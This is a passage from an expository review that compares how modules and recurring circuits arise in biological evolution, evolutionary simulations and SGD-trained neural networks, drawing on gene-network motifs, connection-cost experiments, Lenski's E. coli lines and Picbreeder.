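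Even within a single run, the share doesn't always settle. In one network, it rose from 0.34 to 0.86 between steps 10,000 and 12,000, with no change in accuracy and no sudden change in training error. In another setting, doubling the training length with the same seed and data changed the final share by 0.55. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from runs that were still changing when training ended. Liao and Liang also didn't include a comparison language in which the two rules sometimes disagree, so they couldn't show directly that such data would make the seeds agree.

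### Learning where to start

In all of these experiments, at least some of the starting weights were random. Researchers can instead choose starting weights that help a network learn certain tasks easily. In meta-learning, for example, a program briefly trains a network on many related tasks and adjusts the starting weights so that this brief training works better. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new language rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed about 20,000.

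Bencomo and colleagues tested whether good starting weights could also make different architectures behave alike. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: simple feedforward networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), recurrent networks and transformers. In one task, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from a few labelled pictures.

With ten pictures and random starting weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5% to 84.2% across architectures. With meta-learning, it ranged from 93.5% to 94.6% after a single step, so the gap shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.1. In modular arithmetic, however, clear differences between the architectures remained, and all of them did badly on tasks far from those in meta-training.

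The starting weights were not the only thing that changed. The method, called Meta-SGD, makes each update as

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where α contains a separate step size for each weight and ⊙ means that each gradient is multiplied by its own step size. Meta-learning sets α as well as the starting weights θ, and a negative value in α reverses the direction of a step. The results therefore show the joint effect of the start and the steps. The earlier comparison of 100 and 20,000 examples is more direct evidence that the start can matter as much as the rule.

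Meta-learning also puts information from data into the starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues trained each network for at least 10,000 rounds of four tasks before testing it on a new task. Two networks trained this way could learn the new task in similar ways because of what they learned from earlier tasks, even if they shared no examples of the new one. The researchers compared accuracy, not circuits, so they didn't test this.

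## What evolution suggests about modules and recurring parts

Natural selection is also a simple rule. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit traits from their parents. This rule has produced organisms as different as bacteria and whales. Yet some parts recur in very different species, and the hopeful reply to the critics is that SGD should therefore produce modules and motifs too. If selection alone is enough to produce them in organisms, a simple optimizer might be enough in networks. But if modules also require particular conditions, trained networks may lack them unless training provides something similar.

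### A pattern that recurs in gene networks

Cells use genes to make proteins, and some proteins switch other genes on or off. Biologists can therefore draw a cell's genes as a network, with an arrow from each regulating gene to every gene it controls. In 2002 Uri Alon and colleagues counted the patterns of three connected genes in the known network of the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared the counts with those in randomised networks where every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. A pattern called the feed-forward loop appeared 40 times in the real network and about seven times in an average randomised one. It was also unusually common in yeast and among the neurons of a small worm.

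In a feed-forward loop, gene X controls gene Y, and both control gene Z. In one common version, X switches Y on, and Z needs the proteins of both. When X becomes active, the amount of Y's protein rises as

$$Y(t) = Y_{\max}\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

where h is the time it takes for half the protein to disappear once production stops. If Z needs an amount K of this protein, Z switches on after

$$t = h\,\log_2\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_{\max}-K}$$

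With h = 30 minutes and K at half the maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. A ten-minute burst of X therefore has no effect on Z, so the loop filters out brief signals. When X switches off, Z does too, without a delay. If Y switches Z off instead of on, the same three arrows produce a short pulse of Z, so two cells can have the same motif but use it for different computations.

In 2003 Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner found that most such loops in *E. coli* and yeast had arisen independently, not as copies of one ancestral loop. This suggests that the pattern is useful, though other researchers suspect that some motifs are by-products of how networks grow. Explanations of modules divide in a similar way, according to *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*. Some give modules a direct advantage, such as robustness or easier adaptation, while others treat them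 as a side effect of processes such as gene duplication.

Counting arrows would reveal little about an ordinary feedforward network, because the programmer connects each unit to every unit in the next layer, whatever the network learns. Chris Olah and colleagues therefore look for motifs in what connected features do. In one image network, they found mirrored circuits for dog heads facing left and right, which a later layer combined into a detector for heads facing either way.

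### Goals that change but share subgoals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Alon tested one explanation of modules with simulated evolution. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. The circuits had four inputs and one of two goals:

$$G_1 = (x \;\mathrm{XOR}\; y)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(z \;\mathrm{XOR}\; w)$$

$$G_2 = (x \;\mathrm{XOR}\; y)\;\mathrm{OR}\;(z \;\mathrm{XOR}\; w)$$

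When the goal was always G₁, the circuits that evolved gave the right answers but had no clear division into parts. When the goal alternated between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations, modular circuits evolved, with one module for each XOR and another to combine the results.

Suppose the inputs are x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1. The first XOR gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the correct output is 0 under G₁ and 1 under G₂. An XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three. When the goal changes, a modular circuit can therefore keep the eight gates in its two XOR modules and change only the two or three gates that combine their outputs. In a tangled circuit, a change that fixes one part of the answer often spoils another.

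With a fixed goal, little keeps modules intact. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even simulations that start with modules soon lose them, because so many possible changes connect one module to another. In a network of five modules with ten units each, for example, 82% of all possible connections run between modules.

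There is some evidence from nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) compared the chemical networks of bacteria from different habitats and found that they tended to be more modular in bacteria from more changeable environments. But this correlation doesn't establish that changeable environments cause modularity, and biologists don't know how many natural environments change in a way that preserves subgoals.

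The simulated result has also proved fragile. In 2022 another team tried to repeat a version of the experiment with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a grid of eight pixels. In some runs, the goal alternated between detecting patterns on both sides and detecting one on either side. The networks were non-modular whether or not the goal changed, over a range of mutation rates and population sizes. This was not an exact replication, because the team simplified the original selection procedure and did not try the logic gates. Still, if changing goals were a general cause of modularity, the effect should survive small changes to the method.

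The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour non-modular networks that happen to suit that switch. Modules should help more with changes that a network has never encountered. The team proposed testing this with a long series of different goals that share subgoals, but had not yet done so.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also reports that modularity did not increase in a model with alternating targets, even when only half of the genes had to change. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) propose that modularity can instead evolve when a network must acquire new patterns of gene activity while keeping the old ones, as when one genome has to produce several kinds of tissue. In their model, modules evolve because they prevent the patterns from interfering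 with each other, even if the goals do not keep changing.

### A cost on connections

A simpler condition is that connections take resources. Brains, for example, have to build and maintain nerve fibres and supply them with energy. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this condition alone could produce modules, using the eight-pixel task with a goal that never changed. In one group of 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time.

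They measured modularity with a score called Q. For a network without directions on its connections, the score is

$$Q = \sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where L is the number of connections, l is the number inside module s, and d is the number of connection ends in that module. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven connections, with three inside each triangle and seven ends in each. Treating the triangles as modules gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating the whole network as one module gives 0. Researchers use the division with the highest score.

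The median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the penalty on connections and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, and in none without it, the best division separated the left half of the grid from the right. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed slightly better, perhaps because they had fewer connections to get right.

To find out why selecting for performance alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Very different networks performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone didn't favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Gradient flow in linear networks likewise leaves open which of several equally good solutions the network reaches.

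Networks became sparser and more modular only when selection favoured low connection cost. Making random mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one had neither effect.

When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of three generations, while those that had evolved without it took 65. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Easier adaptation could not have caused the modules, because the goal had never changed while they were evolving. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led modules to form a hierarchy. Without the cost, networks didn't become hierarchical even when given a hierarchical task.

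Weight decay is the closest counterpart in ordinary training to a penalty on each connection, but it can have the opposite effect on wiring. Suppose a unit needs a signal that two other units both carry. One connection of weight 1 has a squared weight of 1, while two connections of weight 0.5 have a total squared weight of 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours two connections, whereas a penalty on each connection would favour one. In 2023 Ziming Liu and colleagues gave units positions in space and added a penalty on long connections to gradient training. This produced visibly modular networks on small mathematical tasks. Like selection, SGD can therefore build modules when the training objective favours them.

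### Twelve populations from one start

An experiment with bacteria shows how much the results of selection vary when the conditions stay the same. In 1988 Richard Lenski put *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain into 12 flasks. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to fresh liquid with a limited supply of sugar. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations.

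All 12 populations came to grow faster than their ancestor in these conditions. Many of the beneficial mutations affected the same genes in several populations, but the exact DNA changes usually differed. This pattern resembles weak universality.

After about 31,500 generations, one population also evolved the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The liquid had contained citrate from the beginning. In 2008 Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of this population. The ability evolved again in some cases, but only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier genetic change had apparently made the later step more likely, which is an example of path dependence.

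The rarity of this event depended on the environment. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured using citrate and obtained 46 independent strains that could use it, some within 12 generations. Both experiments involved mutation and selection, but the ability evolved routinely only in the second.

Most comparisons of retrained networks differ from Lenski's experiment because each run starts from different weights. The BERT copies that Juneja and colleagues studied are a closer match because nearly all their weights started at the same values. They too ended up with different strategies.

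### Modules in trained networks

Networks trained by gradient descent can have some modular structure without an explicit penalty on connections. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues divided image classifiers into groups of neurons, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones. They also often divided more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so training had arranged the weights as well as changing their sizes. But strongly connected neurons don't necessarily perform a recognisable task together. Strong links between groups can also overstate how much the groups affect each other, because the signals on two such links may always cancel.

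In the same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function, searching for the smallest set of weights that a trained network needed for each part of a task. The networks had specialised parts, but they often used different weights to perform the same operation in different contexts, instead of reusing one module as engineers would usually expect in a modular design.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared how such specialisation develops in four small language models with different seeds. Each model had two layers of eight attention heads and no feedforward layers. For each head, they changed its weights slightly and measured whether changes that worsened the model's predictions overall also worsened its prediction of a particular token. If so, the head was helping to predict that token. This gave each token a list of 16 numbers,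 one per head, and a program placed tokens with similar lists close together on a map.

The maps from all four models had a similar elongated shape. In each, tokens that completed a repeated phrase gathered on one side and word endings on the other. This separation appeared as the induction circuit formed. The circuit itself used different heads:

| Seed | Heads that attend to the previous token | Head that attends to the current token | Induction heads |
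|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The number before the colon is the layer and the number after it is the head. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the meaningful difference between the models is how many heads each one used. Two models had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each.

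The models also learned to distinguish blank spaces by how many others came before them. These tokens split off from the rest of the map early in training in only two of the four models, but all four maps eventually had a similar projection made up of such tokens. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why the models differed.

Wang and colleagues describe the common layout as a "body plan" and attribute it to the architecture and the data. All four models shared the optimizer too, so the comparison can't rule out its influence. The similarity may also be less detailed than the maps suggest. In the model they studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens, and it mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole helped or hindered a prediction. Models could be similar in this respect because some tokens are easier to predict than others, even if the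 models divide the work among their heads differently. The map-making program can also distort distances, and the maps were mostly compared by eye.

### The same picture from evolution and from SGD

A more direct comparison comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated their networks to produce the next 15. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. The networks began small and gained units and connections as they evolved.

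In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) converted three of the evolved networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into ordinary layered networks that each performed exactly the same computation as the original. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce each picture. They trained for 100,000 steps and used every pixel at each step, so there was no noise from random batches.

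The trained and evolved networks drew practically identical pictures. Since the input is just a position, each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, which makes the internal computation visible. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and later units reused it. The trained skull network built the two sides from irregular patches that became symmetrical only at the output. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the patterns in the trained butterfly network as asymmetric, finely detailed and unrelated to the insect's main structures.

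Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's tangled organisation a fractured entangled representation and the evolved network's orderly organisation a unified factored representation.

The earlier absolute-value example shows that networks with identical outputs can still have such a difference. Suppose a pixel's brightness should equal |x|. One network has a single unit that computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight of 1, while network A adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Raising the first network's weight to 1.2 brightens both sides equally, but raising the weight on ReLU(x) in network A to 1.2 gives 0.6 at x = 0.5 and still 0.5 at x = −0.5. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations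 can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

Kumar and colleagues checked several other explanations. The trained networks remained tangled when every unit used ReLU instead of the mixture of functions in the evolved networks. A change of coordinates could reveal a hidden order, so they redrew the skull network's activations along their main directions of variation, but this made them only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull kept its structure while the trained one became distorted.

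However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SGD. The evolved skull descended from symmetrical pictures that people had liked before anyone had seen a skull, and visitors may have preferred networks whose mutations gave attractive variations. The trained network had a single target from the start, and its error didn't depend on whether it could draw other skulls. The converted networks were also fully connected, and when the researchers tried SGD on the skull's original sparse architecture, all three runs got stuck before reproducing the picture.

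Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed goal may matter more than the optimizer. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but gave it particular Picbreeder images as targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original networks. This fits the earlier simulations, in which evolution towards a fixed goal also failed to produce orderly networks.

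Later work supports a larger role for the conditions. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls. But the network didn't have separate parts for features such as the mouth or eyes, so its organisation lay somewhere between the other two. SGD also doesn't always produce a tangled result. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions made of reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

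Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are tangled in a similar way. As one piece of evidence, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The error is indirect evidence, because a model could use one circuit for addition and still misread the question about animals. Orderly organisation could still have practical benefits. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that orderly networks from Picbreeder are better at retaining what they have learned when they learn something new.

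None of this establishes how similar two trained networks are, because Kumar and colleagues compared trained networks with evolved ones but not with other trained networks. Networks trained on the skull in separate runs might all be tangled in the same way, or each in a different way.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

The most obvious difference between evolution and gradient descent is how they find improvements. A mutation is a random change, whereas the gradient gives the slope of the error for every weight at once. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error worse. Modules help random search because they confine the damage from a bad mutation to one part. Gradient descent can adjust many weights together, so it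 may work better than random search on a heavily interconnected network and benefit less from modules. Modules probably still help, because a network that has to change most of its weights tends to adapt more slowly than one that has to change a few.

Evolution can also change the parts themselves. A mutation may duplicate a gene along with its connections, and the spare copy can then take on a new role. In ordinary training the architecture is fixed, so SGD can't copy a useful group of units into another part of the network. Duplication may have produced some of the modules in cells, and ordinary training can't produce modules that way.

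Humans and mice both have four-chambered hearts because their common ancestor had one, so the shared design doesn't show that evolution would produce it twice. Two networks with different random starting weights have no common ancestor, so the relevant examples in biology are parts that arose independently, such as the feed-forward loops in bacteria and yeast.

It is also unclear which biological process corresponds to a training run. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the next generation's traits. A network trained by SGD keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so in this respect a training run is more like one animal's lifetime of learning.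 If so, some of the modules in brains may come from a genetic plan that has no counterpart in training except the architecture that programmers choose.

Training may also have the conditions that produced modules in simulated evolution, but in a different form. Text from programmers, cooks and judges requires different predictions but shares much of the same grammar and vocabulary. Each random batch contains a different mixture of such text, so the immediate goal of training keeps changing while many subgoals stay the same. The team that tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment suggested that SGD might create modules in this way, but had not tested the idea.
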